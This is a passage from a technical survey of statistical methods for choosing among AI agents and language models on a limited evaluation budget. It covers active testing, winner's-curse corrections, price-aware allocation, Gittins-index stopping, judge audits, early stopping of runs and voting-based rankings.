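Another option is to divide the pool into groups before the evaluation, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's average by its share of the pool. All queries in a group then get the same weight, and no single query can get an extreme one.

The earlier signal marks 30% of the pool and captures 70% of the discordant queries. Running only the marked queries reduces the number needed from 480 to about 206, but only if the signal doesn't favor either agent. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on that assumption has to sample both marked and unmarked queries. The best plan splits the runs about evenly between the two groups and needs about 400 shared queries. Protecting against a misleading signal therefore reduces the saving from 57% to about 17%.

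The simplest protection is to use adaptive selection only to narrow the field, then run the finalists on a fresh random sample of queries. This sample gives an unbiased comparison without weights, no matter how the evaluator chose the earlier queries. For two finalists that succeed on 62% and 58% of queries and disagree on 10%, 100 fresh queries take 200 runs and put the better one ahead about 90% of the time. The fresh sample can't bring back an agent that the earlier queries wrongly eliminated, so the first rounds should also include some random queries.

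### Active testing of language models

Active testing estimates one model's average score or loss from few labels. It uses a rule to select which examples to label, then weights the results to correct for that selection. It doesn't choose between models, but its results show whether the weights work well in practice.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five classification tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. A "surrogate" model was given a few labelled examples in its prompt and predicted the answer to every query. Queries on which the surrogate and the tested model differed most had the highest chance of being labelled, and LURE corrected the result. Across four tasks, four Llama 2 configurations and budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.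 A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times larger.

They also tried choosing queries from the surrogate's predictions alone, so the tested model only had to run on the selected queries. This worked almost as well in their tests and would save runs in addition to labels. However, the loss they measured was based on the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. A coding agent that returns a patch gives no such probability, so the savings may not carry over.

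The method failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model acted as its own surrogate on a sentiment dataset, because of wrong labels. Of the 45 queries on which the model's loss was highest, 75% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared after Berrada and colleagues removed 136 high-loss queries. Selecting queries for surprising results tends to pick out labelling errors, so it makes sense to check the labels of any query that strongly affects the outcome.

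LURE did worse with written answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, two versions of it failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks, because the surrogate gave many queries that were hard for the tested model a low chance of being selected. Dividing the queries into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers varied, and sampling at random within each group, saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

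*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) kept LURE but turned each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement about the model's second-choice answer. The model's uncertainty about that statement set the question's chance of selection. On two medical datasets and one of school science questions, the best rule had about 40% less error than random sampling, averaged over budgets from 5% to 50% of the pool.

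The 40% figure is probably optimistic, because it came from the best of nine rules and each rule's result was an average of only ten runs. Only two of the nine rules beat random sampling overall. Using the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error, and the worst rule increased it 47-fold.

One of the nine rules picked a cluster of similar questions first and then a question within it. Multiplying the two chances produced some very small probabilities and therefore very large weights. On two of the three datasets, the weighted estimate had a larger error than the plain, biased average of the same questions. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, its error was more than three times as large. An unbiased estimate can therefore be less accurate than a biased one, especially with few labels and uneven selection chances.

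### Why the winner's score is too high

Choosing an agent for its high score biases that score upward, even when the queries are a random sample. Suppose ten agents all solve exactly 60% of queries. By chance, some do better than others in the evaluation, and the evaluator picks the one with the highest average. The table gives the average score of the winner over many such evaluations, using a normal approximation and Kotawala's median factor for the effect of sharing queries:

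| Queries per agent | Separate queries | Shared queries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| 500 | 63.4% | 62.3% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is smaller when the agents really do differ in ability, because the winner then owes less of its lead to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, or 1.54 for ten agents. If the measured scores of ten agents have a standard deviation of 10 points and about half of the variance is real, the winner's score is about 7 to 8 points too high.

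Adaptive allocation doesn't remove this bias. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the winner's average is too high under lil'UCB, a fixed-confidence relative of UCB-E. Losing agents' averages tend to be too low, according to *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020). An agent that has bad luck early gets few further runs, so its average has little chance to recover. Both biases make the winner's lead look larger than it is.

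Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much public leaderboards overstate the top agent's score. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of tasks, rank the agents on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its full-benchmark average. They then scale this excess down to account for the larger number of tasks in the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. This is only 0.9 points, but 7 of the 13 new records set there in 2025 were by less than that.

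The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. The airline part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, has only 50 tasks, and the correction lowered the leader's score there from 69.0% to 65.9%. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the agents on half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known success rates, it reduced the overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The method requires every agent's result on every task, so it can't be applied directly to the incomplete results of an adaptive evaluation.

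Tuning prompts on the same questions used to report the result causes a similar problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. On average, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. Part of this gap may be a real advantage of the best prompt, because the reference is close to the average of all the shortlisted prompts. Using the best prompt's score to judge whether tuning had beaten the default prompt gave the same answer as the reference in only 109 of 176 cases. Choosing a prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half raised this to 121, and averaging ten such splits raised it to 135.

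For an adaptive evaluation, the most reliable correction is to set aside some random queries at the start and run only the winner on them at the end. With 100 held-out queries, this takes only 100 runs, and a score near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. It also gives a less biased estimate of the running cost, since an agent chosen partly for being cheap will tend to cost more than it did during selection.

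If the evaluator also uses the held-out queries to choose between finalists, some of the bias returns. For two equally good agents that disagree on 10% of queries, the higher of their two scores on the same 100 queries is about 1.3 percentage points too high on average. That bias may be acceptable if using the queries this way leads to a better choice.

Small benchmarks leave little room for a held-out set. Setting aside 20 of 50 tasks would give the held-out score a standard error of about 11 points and leave only 30 tasks for choosing the agent. With so few tasks, it is usually better to use all of them to choose the agent and report the winner's score with a note that it is probably too high.

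## Unequal costs, cheap judges and the decision to stop

Most of the calculations so far assume that every run costs the same, but agents' prices can differ tenfold. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass over several benchmarks with different models in the same scaffold. GAIA costs $1,305 with Claude 5, $297 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $122 with GPT-5.5. The order changes between benchmarks. Gemini is the cheapest of the three on Commit0, where agents write software libraries, and the most expensive on SWE-bench Verified.

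### Information per dollar

Suppose agent A costs $1 per run and agent B costs $9, and the evaluator has $2,000 to choose between them. One solves 62% of queries and the other 58%. With equal numbers of runs on separate queries, the budget covers 200 of each. One more run of either agent would then reduce the variance of the estimated gap by the same amount, but $9 buys nine runs of A or one of B. The evaluator should therefore move money to A until the last dollar spent on each agent reduces the variance equally. This happens when the number of runs is proportional to

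(standard deviation of one result) / √(price of one run)

so A gets three times as many runs as B.

| Plan | Runs of A | Runs of B | Chance of choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs, separate queries | 200 | 200 | 79% |
| Runs adjusted for price, separate queries | 500 | 167 | 82% |
| Equal runs, shared queries | 200 | 200 | 88% |

The last row uses Kotawala's median factor for shared queries. When the two agents' results are equally variable, adjusting for price reduces the variance by at most half, however far apart their prices are. Sharing queries typically reduces the variance by slightly more than half, so it is usually the better plan for two finalists.

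The adjustment also requires knowing the prices in advance, but the price of a run depends on how many steps the agent takes. Suppose 19 runs in 20 cost $0.50 and the other costs $32, for an average of about $2.08. After ten runs, there is a 60% chance that the evaluator has seen only $0.50 runs and estimates the average cost at about a quarter of its true value. The agent then gets too many runs, and the budget may run out before the other agents have had enough runs.

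Canceling expensive runs causes a different error if the evaluator leaves them out of the average. Suppose a quarter of an agent's runs would cost more than $5, and the agent would solve 20% of those queries and 70% of the others. Its true score is 57.5%, but the average over the runs that finish within $5 is 70%. Counting the canceled runs as failures gives 52.5%, which is the right score if the agent will have the same $5 limit in use. The evaluator should set the limit before the evaluation and apply it to every agent.

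### The Gittins index

GittinsEval, the method of Xie and colleagues, takes price into account each time it chooses what to run. It describes each candidate's mean score by a normal distribution, which in the general version starts at 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. After a batch of B queries, a candidate with mean m and variance v gets the updated values

new mean = m + (batch average − m) × v / (v + 1/(4B))

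1 / (new variance) = 1/v + 4B

If a new candidate solves six of its first eight queries, its mean rises to 64% and its standard deviation falls to 13 points.

Evaluators can use the Gittins index to decide whether more testing of a candidate is worth the price. The index is the score a known alternative would need for the evaluator to be indifferent between switching to it and paying to keep testing the candidate. It is higher if the candidate has done well, its score is very uncertain or its runs are cheap. GittinsEval always runs the candidate with the highest index.

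With only one batch left, the index G is the number for which

average of max(updated mean − G, 0) = cost of the batch

Suppose two candidates both have a mean of 60%, and one more batch would typically move either mean by 5 points. If the batch costs the equivalent of 0.1 points of score for one candidate and 0.5 points for the other, their indices are 68.3% and 64.5%. The cheaper candidate would run next even if the expensive one had a mean of 63%. When more than one batch remains, the calculation works backward from the last one. GittinsEval does this calculation before the evaluation starts and looks up the results during it.

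The evaluator must decide how much money a point of score is worth. GittinsEval multiplies every cost by λ, which was 0.0001 in the experiments, so 100 units of cost were worth one percentage point of score. Once a candidate has run on every query, its index is its score. If that index is the highest, no other candidate is worth the cost of further testing, and the evaluation stops. This policy maximizes the expected score minus the cost if the scores are normally distributed, the candidates are independent and the evaluator may choose only a fully tested candidate.

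GittinsEval doesn't require the evaluator to set an acceptable error probability. An evaluator with a fixed budget can stop it at any time, and it then recommends the candidate with the highest mean after subtracting one standard deviation. The candidate at 64% after eight runs would lose to one at 60% after 40 runs, because the second estimate is more certain.

In tests on language models and prompts, simple regret was often close to zero after spending 1% to 2% of the cost of the full table, and the stopping signal usually came at 1% to 10%. Xie and colleagues chose λ partly from tests on the same benchmarks, so that value may work less well elsewhere. When all runs cost the same, a form of Thompson sampling did about as well as their method on two of the three larger benchmarks. They also used one fixed price per query for each model and left costs that vary between runs for future work.

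The stopping signal is less useful for a short list of agents, because it can't come until one candidate has run on the whole pool. With 122 equally priced candidates, that costs less than 1% as much as evaluating them all, but with ten it costs 10%.

### Checking a cheap judge

Grading can cost far more than running the agent, as with the legal memos. A judge model could grade a memo for a few cents, but its errors may favor one agent. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of judge scores is enough to guarantee a good choice.

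The proof uses two agents and a judge that passes half of each agent's outputs. The first agent's passing outputs have a true value of 1.0 and its others 0.2, so its true mean is 0.6. For the second agent, the values are 0.8 and 0, so the mean is 0.4. If the agents were swapped, the judge's scores would look the same, so an evaluator who sees only those scores can't tell which agent is better.

Human audits can correct the judge. Let F be the judge's score, Y the human's and π the probability of an audit. Each audited output counts as

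F + (Y − F) / π

and each unaudited output counts as F. Suppose the judge gives ten similar memos 0.9 each, a lawyer would give them 0.5, and each has a 10% chance of an audit. If the lawyer reads one, it counts as 0.9 − 0.4/0.1 = −3.1. The average over all ten is then (9 × 0.9 − 3.1)/10 = 0.5, which matches the lawyer's view. As with selected queries, this works only if every output has some chance of an audit and the evaluator records that chance.

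A poor judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a similar correction with judges that all fail on the same 8% of cases, and its confidence intervals remain valid. But the judge has to be fairly accurate to save money. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 60% and the judge disagrees with the lawyer on 15% of its memos. If the judge scores 1,000 memos and the lawyer audits 100 of them at random, the standard error is 4.0 points. Without the judge, the lawyer would need to read about 150 memos for the same precision. If the judge disagreed on 25% of memos, using it would save nothing unless the evaluator gave its scores less weight.

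PP-LUCB, the algorithm from Ao and colleagues, decides which agents to run and which outputs to audit. It picks a leader and a challenger as LUCB does. The judge scores both outputs, and the algorithm then audits each with a probability proportional to the judge's root-mean-square error on similar outputs, estimated from earlier audits. If the mean squared error is 0.25 for one kind of output and 0.05 for another, the first kind is about 2.2 times as likely to be audited.

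In simulations with four agents, where an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge's score, this cut the total cost by 48% to 50% compared with auditing at a constant rate. In another simulation, with just the two kinds of output above, the saving was only 8%. An evaluator who knew the judge's error rates from the start would have saved 21%.

PP-LUCB is a fixed-confidence method, and it can run for a very long time before it meets its guarantee. In the first set of simulations, it stopped after an average cost of 809 judge calls when the best agent led by 10 points. By the paper's formula, the judge scores alone would still leave a margin of error of about 11 points for an agent with 400 runs, so these simulations apparently used a less strict stopping rule than the one in the proof. In the November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues report a test with four candidates in which PP-LUCB did not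 stop within 2,000 rounds in any of 1,000 repetitions. An evaluator with a fixed budget can still use PP-LUCB's audit rule and correction, then choose the agent with the highest corrected average when the money runs out, but that choice has no guaranteed limit on its probability of error.

PP-LUCB's results on real data are mixed. It picked the best of three systems for prioritizing support tickets in all 40 trials while auditing about 10% of the outputs. However, all three systems were about 85% accurate, and the winner led by 17 points because the score penalized output length, which can be measured without a human audit. On MT-Bench, where six language models answered open-ended questions, PP-LUCB found the best model in only 32% of trials.

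### One label for several agents

An audit is better value if its result can be used to grade more than one agent. A lawyer's score for one memo applies only to that memo, but the correct category of a customer's request can be used to grade every agent that tried to classify it. In their revision, Ao and colleagues tested four combinations of model and prompt on 385 banking requests from the BANKING77 dataset, and all four gave the same answer to 338 of them.

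Drawing requests at random from the whole set took an average of 222 labels to find a combination within one percentage point of the best. Drawing only from the 47 requests where the answers disagreed reduced the average to 28, and choosing adaptively among those reduced it to 24. Skipping the requests with unanimous answers therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

They also developed an algorithm that decides jointly which agents to run on a query and whether to buy its label. Its expected cost approaches the theoretical minimum as the allowed error probability shrinks to zero. But in a simulation with three agents and an error probability of 5%, it cost 4,585 units on average, compared with 4,316 for a simpler plan that ran all three agents on every query and then decided whether to buy the label.

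### Choosing by pairwise preference

For open-ended work, people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to score each one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) studies how to choose a model from such comparisons when the models have different, known prices. Each comparison costs the sum of the two models' prices.

Their method assumes that one model, the Condorcet winner, beats every other model more than half the time. All the preference data they examined had such a winner, but many of the other models couldn't be ranked consistently. In one set of image-related tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which usually beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

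If there is a Condorcet winner, a model that usually loses to any other model can't be the best. The evaluator can therefore rule it out using whichever opponent gives the most evidence per dollar. For model i against model j, this amount is

d(pᵢⱼ, 0.5) / (cᵢ + cⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that i wins, c is the price of an answer, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results reveal that pᵢⱼ differs from one half.

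In an example with three models, A beats B 63% of the time and C 65% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. At equal prices, A is the best opponent for ruling out C. If A costs more than about 3.5 times as much as each of the others, comparing C with B gives more evidence per dollar. The evaluator can then choose A without comparing it with C. This shortcut fails if there is no Condorcet winner (a model that beats every other model), because C might then beat A.

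Gharat and colleagues simulated their method with preferences from Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. The method cost only 2.4% to 5.9% less than a version that ignored prices, and the two versions' confidence intervals overlapped on all four datasets. The stopping rule mattered more, since changing it while choosing pairs the same way cut the cost by 40% or more on three datasets and by 4% on the fourth.

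This too is a fixed-confidence method, and the tests used an error probability of one in ten billion. With a fixed budget, the evaluator could choose pairs in the same way and, when the budget runs out, pick the model with the least total evidence against it. That total includes the evidence from every opponent that has beaten the model more than half the time.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines human preferences with a judge's predictions of them. Its method, PP-Rank, uses importance weights so that frequently compared pairs don't dominate the ranking, and gives the judge's predictions less weight where they are poor. In synthetic tests, PP-Rank reduced costs by up to 53% without reducing precision. Its confidence statements apply at an end point set in advance, which suits a fixed budget. Unless the judge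 is perfect, every pair must keep some chance of selection, so the evaluator can't spend the whole budget on the two leaders.

### Ending a run early

An evaluator can also save money by ending a run once its result is predictable. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing the fix. Their system, EarlyEval, checks each run after every step with two small classifiers, one for success and one for failure. If either predicts its outcome with enough confidence, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

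The classifiers learn from other agents' completed runs on the same benchmark. They use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and how recently the agent edited a file. Comparing the run with a reference solution, if one exists, also helps, but without this comparison the saving in steps on SWE-bench Verified fell only from 26.0% to 24.7%. The table shows results at the recommended thresholds, all for agents that were not in the training data. For TerminalBench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the training data excluded either the agent's model or its scaffold.

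| Benchmark | Confidence threshold | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen model | 0.90 | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unseen scaffold | 0.85 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon, using software tools | 0.90 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of the runs early and predicted the outcomes of 95% of those correctly, so about 1.7% of all recorded results were wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 saved 63% of the steps but raised the average error in an agent's score to 4.1 points.

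The errors can be larger for the best agents. On TerminalBench, the success predictions were unreliable, so Shi and colleagues ranked the agents using only the failure predictions, which can lower a score but never raise it. With unseen models, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points in the OpenHands scaffold and 1.2 in Claude Code, so the estimated gap between these two leading agents was off by 3.4 points. Strong agents may recover from situations where the weaker agents in the training data usually failed.

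For choosing an agent, it is therefore safer to use EarlyEval in the first rounds and let the finalists' runs finish. The evaluator could also finish a random fifth of the runs that EarlyEval would stop and use their real results to correct the predictions, as human audits correct a judge. This would give up about a fifth of the savings. Neither approach works on a new benchmark, because it has no completed runs to learn from.

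### When to stop the whole evaluation

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends testing once a score is precise enough. In the validation tests, "precise enough" meant a 97% credible interval less than 5 points wide. A second rule stops testing when more runs barely narrow the interval. If the measured success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width, because even a rare success can matter in a safety test.

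In nine tests of language models, each planned as 200 queries with ten runs per query, optstop removed 57% to 97% of the runs. The scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Much of this saving probably comes from the ten repeats, so optstop would save less on a plan with one run per query.

Like adaptive testing, optstop measures weak agents more precisely than choosing the best one requires. Measuring a score of 42% to within 2.5 points at 97% confidence takes about 1,800 runs, so an evaluator choosing an agent should base the stopping rule on each agent's gap from the leader rather than on the precision of its score.

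Stopping at the first significant result is unreliable if the evaluator repeats an ordinary significance test as data come in. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. PP-LUCB and the method of Gharat and colleagues avoid this with stricter thresholds that remain valid however often the evaluator checks. These thresholds are one reason both methods take so long to stop.

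A buyer who only wants a good agent can instead compare the price of more testing with what it could gain. Suppose one agent leads by 3 points with a standard error of 3 points, and the buyer had no earlier reason to prefer either. The other agent has about a 16% chance of being better, and the expected loss from choosing the leader now is 0.25 points. If the buyer will give the agent 10,000 tasks and values each solved task at $20, that loss comes to $500. Even a perfect further test would be worth no more than that, although the lead is far from statistically significant.

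## When best means more than one average score

Pricing every solved task at $20, as the buyer did, treats all tasks as equally valuable. If the work is of several kinds, an agent may be strong at one and weak at another, and the choice can depend on how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose three agents have these true success rates:

| | Share of the work | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
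| Bug fixes | 40% | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Data analysis | 35% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Web research | 25% | 50% | 58% | 64% |
| Weighted average | | 58.0% | 70.0% | 63.4% |
| Share of the work on which the agent is best | | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Head-to-head votes | | loses to both | beats A | beats both |

B has the highest average because it is so far ahead on data analysis. A is the best agent for the largest share of the work. In the last row, each task type votes for the better of two agents, with as many votes as its share of the work. C gets 60% of the votes against A and 65% against B, so it is the Condorcet winner. (With three equal shares, the last two rules couldn't disagree, because an agent that is best on two of the three types also beats every rival on those two.)

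If every solved task is worth the same, the average is the right measure. Voting makes more sense when scores on different tasks aren't comparable, as with points in different video games.

The rule also determines which run to do next. For the average, the choice is between B and C, and the best plan divides their runs among all three task types in proportion to each type's share times the standard deviation of the difference between the two agents. With separate queries, about 42% of the runs go to bug fixes, 31% to data analysis and 27% to web research.

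If the winner is the agent with the most task wins, more runs on data analysis would be wasted, because B's lead there is safe. The runs should go to A and C on bug fixes and to B and C on web research, since a reversal in either contest would change the winner. If the winner is chosen by head-to-head vote, the close contest between A and C on bug fixes doesn't matter, because C beats A even if it loses there. The runs should instead check whether C is really ahead of B on both bug fixes and web research.

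### Turning votes into a ranking

Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in the real preference data they checked, but majority preferences can also form a cycle that leaves no such winner. The Kemeny–Young method still gives an answer in that case. It treats each task's ranking of the agents as a vote and finds the overall ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with those votes. But the number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the number of agents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which combines rankings from many games, gives a figure of about 21 trillion for 16 candidates.

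Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace this search with a smoother problem. Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) gives each agent a rating θ. Whenever a task ranks agent i above agent j, the ratings incur a penalty of

1 / (1 + exp((θᵢ − θⱼ)/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. It is near 0 if i's rating is well above j's, one half if the ratings are equal, and near 1 if they are the wrong way round. SCO adjusts the ratings to minimize the total penalty, then sorts the agents by rating.

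Elo, the rating system from chess, assigns ratings that best predict how often each agent beats each of the others. An agent rated 100 points above another has a predicted 64% chance of beating it. Elo can rank another agent above the Condorcet winner. Suppose three of five task types rank three agents X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival on three of the five types, so it is the Condorcet winner. But Y wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and X wins only 6, so Elo ranks Y first.

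SCO can't rate Y above X. For any pair of agents, the penalties for the two possible orders add up to 1, so raising an agent's rating lowers the total penalty against every rival it beats in a majority of votes. X is the Condorcet winner, so it beats every rival and its rating goes to the top of the allowed range. X may still not be the better choice, because it finishes last on two types of task, while Y never finishes last.

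Across 865 sets of real votes, SCO's rankings disagreed with the best possible ranking on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the kind of data. In simulated tournaments, it was the most accurate of the methods tested when at least 59% of the results were missing, as is usual in an adaptive evaluation.

### Active evaluation of general agents

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) applies these ranking methods while results are still coming in. In each round, a method picks one task and two agents, receives one noisy score for each agent, and reports a ranking of all m agents. The evaluation then compares that ranking with the true one.

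The error measure concentrates on the true top k agents. It combines the share of them missing from the reported top k with the share of pairs among them that the ranking puts in the wrong order:

error = α × (share missing) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs in the wrong order)

α = (m − k) / (m − 1)

If k is 1, only finding the best agent counts, and if k equals m, only the order counts. The final score is the average error over all rounds, so a method does better if it finds the right ranking earlier.

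With eight agents and k = 3, α is 5/7. A ranking that puts the fourth-best agent in second place, but is otherwise correct, has an error of 5/7 × 1/3, or 0.24. A ranking that swaps the best two agents has an error of only 2/7 × 1/3, or 0.10, even though an evaluator using it would choose the wrong agent. The main results use k = 3 and k = 8, so they are only indirect evidence about picking the single best agent.

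The study compares 17 methods. The simplest picks tasks and agents at random and ranks the agents by average score. Another uses upper confidence bounds to choose the agents. The rest include versions of Elo, SCO, several voting rules and Nash averaging, which treats the evaluation as a game where one player chooses agents and the other looks for tasks on which agents score badly. Eleven of the 17 choose both the task and the agents at random, so the study tests ways of combining results more than ways of choosing which evaluations to run.

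The synthetic tests used 8 agents and 50 tasks, with each task's ranking a random variation on the true one. The Atari test used published results for eight players on 57 games, among them a human expert, a player that moves at random and several trained agents. The study simulated new scores from the published means and standard deviations, after putting every game on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds with k = 3:

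| Method | Synthetic, tasks mostly agree | Synthetic, tasks differ more | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, random choices | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Upper confidence bounds | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| SCO | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

Nash averaging did much worse than all of these on the synthetic data, with errors of 0.124 and 0.285, because it concentrated on tasks whose rankings could be far from the true one. Lanctot and colleagues recommend Elo as a reliable choice and SCO as the best for Atari.

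The true ranking of agents on Atari is unknown, so the study used the Kemeny–Young ranking computed from the 57 games as the truth. SCO is built to approximate that ranking, whereas an average score measures something else. The large error for averages in the Atari column therefore shows that the two definitions of "best" give different results, not that averaging needs more data. An evaluator who cares about the average could not use this column to choose a method.

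The budgets are also large. Each round takes two runs, so 10,000 rounds on the synthetic data are enough to run every agent on every task 50 times. With k = 3, several methods reached zero error within 2,000 rounds, but that is still ten runs per agent on each task. The experiments did not include any language-model agents.

### Choosing tasks by proportional representation

The last method in the table is one of the few that try to choose tasks deliberately. It ranks the agents on each task by their running average scores and treats each ranking as a vote. It then looks for a smaller set of tasks that represents the different rankings in proportion to how common they are. It draws 95% of its tasks from this set and the rest from the whole pool, and uses a voting rule to combine the rankings.

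This method had the lowest error when the tasks differed more. Lanctot and colleagues credit the way it selects tasks, but their appendix shows that the best setting kept all 50 tasks, so the method was in effect drawing tasks at random. The appendix suggests that the benefit may instead come from averaging each task's scores before voting.

Settings that removed tasks had mixed results. On the synthetic data with more variation, dropping nearly a quarter of the tasks matched or beat the best of the other methods in the long run. On Atari, dropping 22% of the games raised the error from 0.045 to 0.075, and dropping 57% raised it to 0.123. A smaller set of tasks could be worthwhile if each new task is expensive to set up, but these experiments didn't include that cost.

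### A separate winner for each kind of task

An evaluator who can send each type of job to a different agent doesn't have to combine the results across types. In the first example, using A for bug fixes, B for data analysis and C for web research would solve 75.5% of the work, compared with 70.0% for B alone. The evaluation then consists of several best-arm problems with a shared budget, and runs should go to the types of job where choosing the wrong agent is most likely to substantially reduce the amount of work solved.

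*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for collections of games. Its rule, Regret Change Potential (RCP), calculates a confidence interval for every agent on every game. For the agent currently leading a game, the potential is its average minus its lower bound. For any other agent, it is that agent's upper bound minus the leader's average. RCP runs the agent-game pair with the highest potential, then recalculates.

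For example, with 95% Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples:

| Task type | Agent | Solved so far | Interval | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | A (leader) | 14 of 20 | 48–85% | 22 points |
| Bug fixes | C | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 13 points |
| Data analysis | B (leader) | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 20 points |
| Data analysis | C | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | −7 points |

RCP would run A on bug fixes next. B on data analysis has the second-highest potential, which shows a weakness of the rule: the leader's potential does not depend on how far behind the other agents are. Even at its lower bound of 70%, B would be ahead of C's average of 60%, so learning more about B is unlikely to change the choice.

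Stephenson and colleagues replayed recorded results from two frameworks. The General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI) supplied 108 arcade-style games with 27 agents, and Ludii supplied 1,085 board games and puzzles with up to 29 versions of one search program. After one initial run of every pair, each method had 50,000 more. That is about 17 runs per pair on GVGAI but only about two on Ludii. The figures show how much lower RCP's results were, averaged over the whole evaluation:

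| | GVGAI | Ludii |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regret, compared with UCB-E | 36% lower | 36% lower |
| Simple regret, compared with equal allocation | 65% lower | 56% lower |
| Share of games with the wrong agent, compared with UCB-E | 10% lower | 11% lower |

Regret falls much more than wrong choices do. Agents tend to win or lose a given game almost every time, so many games have several agents that are equally or nearly equally good. Trying to tell them apart uses up runs and barely changes the regret. RCP soon stops choosing such games because the interval for an agent that always wins shrinks quickly.

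Two earlier methods, successive halving and successive rejects, were at a disadvantage because they had to divide the budget equally among the games in advance. This left only 46 runs per Ludii game for up to 29 agents. Successive halving could allocate only about 54% of its budget by its schedule, so it allocated the rest at random.

A version of RCP that gives every game the same number of runs had lower regret than the full version early on, and it picked the right agent in more games overall. The full version had lower regret in the long run, by an average of 17.6% on Ludii. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore start with equal runs for each kind of task, and shift runs between tasks only once the best agent for some of them is clear.

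RCP can also abandon the best agent after bad luck, because an agent's interval doesn't change until that agent runs again. Intervals that widen over time prevent this, but they gave the worst results of the six kinds tested. The experiments also counted every run equally against the budget, although games vary greatly in length.

### Accuracy, speed and other objectives

Sometimes the evaluator measures several qualities of each agent and doesn't want to decide in advance how to trade them off. An agent is dominated if another is better on every measure, and the undominated agents form the Pareto set. Suppose three agents solve 70%, 64% and 60% of tasks and take 9, 3 and 5 minutes per task. The second agent dominates the third because it is faster and more accurate. The first two form the Pareto set, and the choice between them depends on how much the evaluator values speed.

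*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents CoPSI, a method that looks for this set under a fixed budget and resembles successive rejects. In each round, CoPSI gives every remaining configuration the same number of runs, calculated from the total price of testing them all. It then removes the configuration whose status is clearest, accepting it as undominated or rejecting it as dominated.

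For a dominated configuration, clarity is the smallest advantage that a better configuration has over it on any measure. If one configuration scores 0.50 for accuracy and 0.40 for speed and another scores 0.56 and 0.70, the second dominates the first by only 0.06. Its large lead in speed doesn't help, because a small error in the accuracy scores could change the result.

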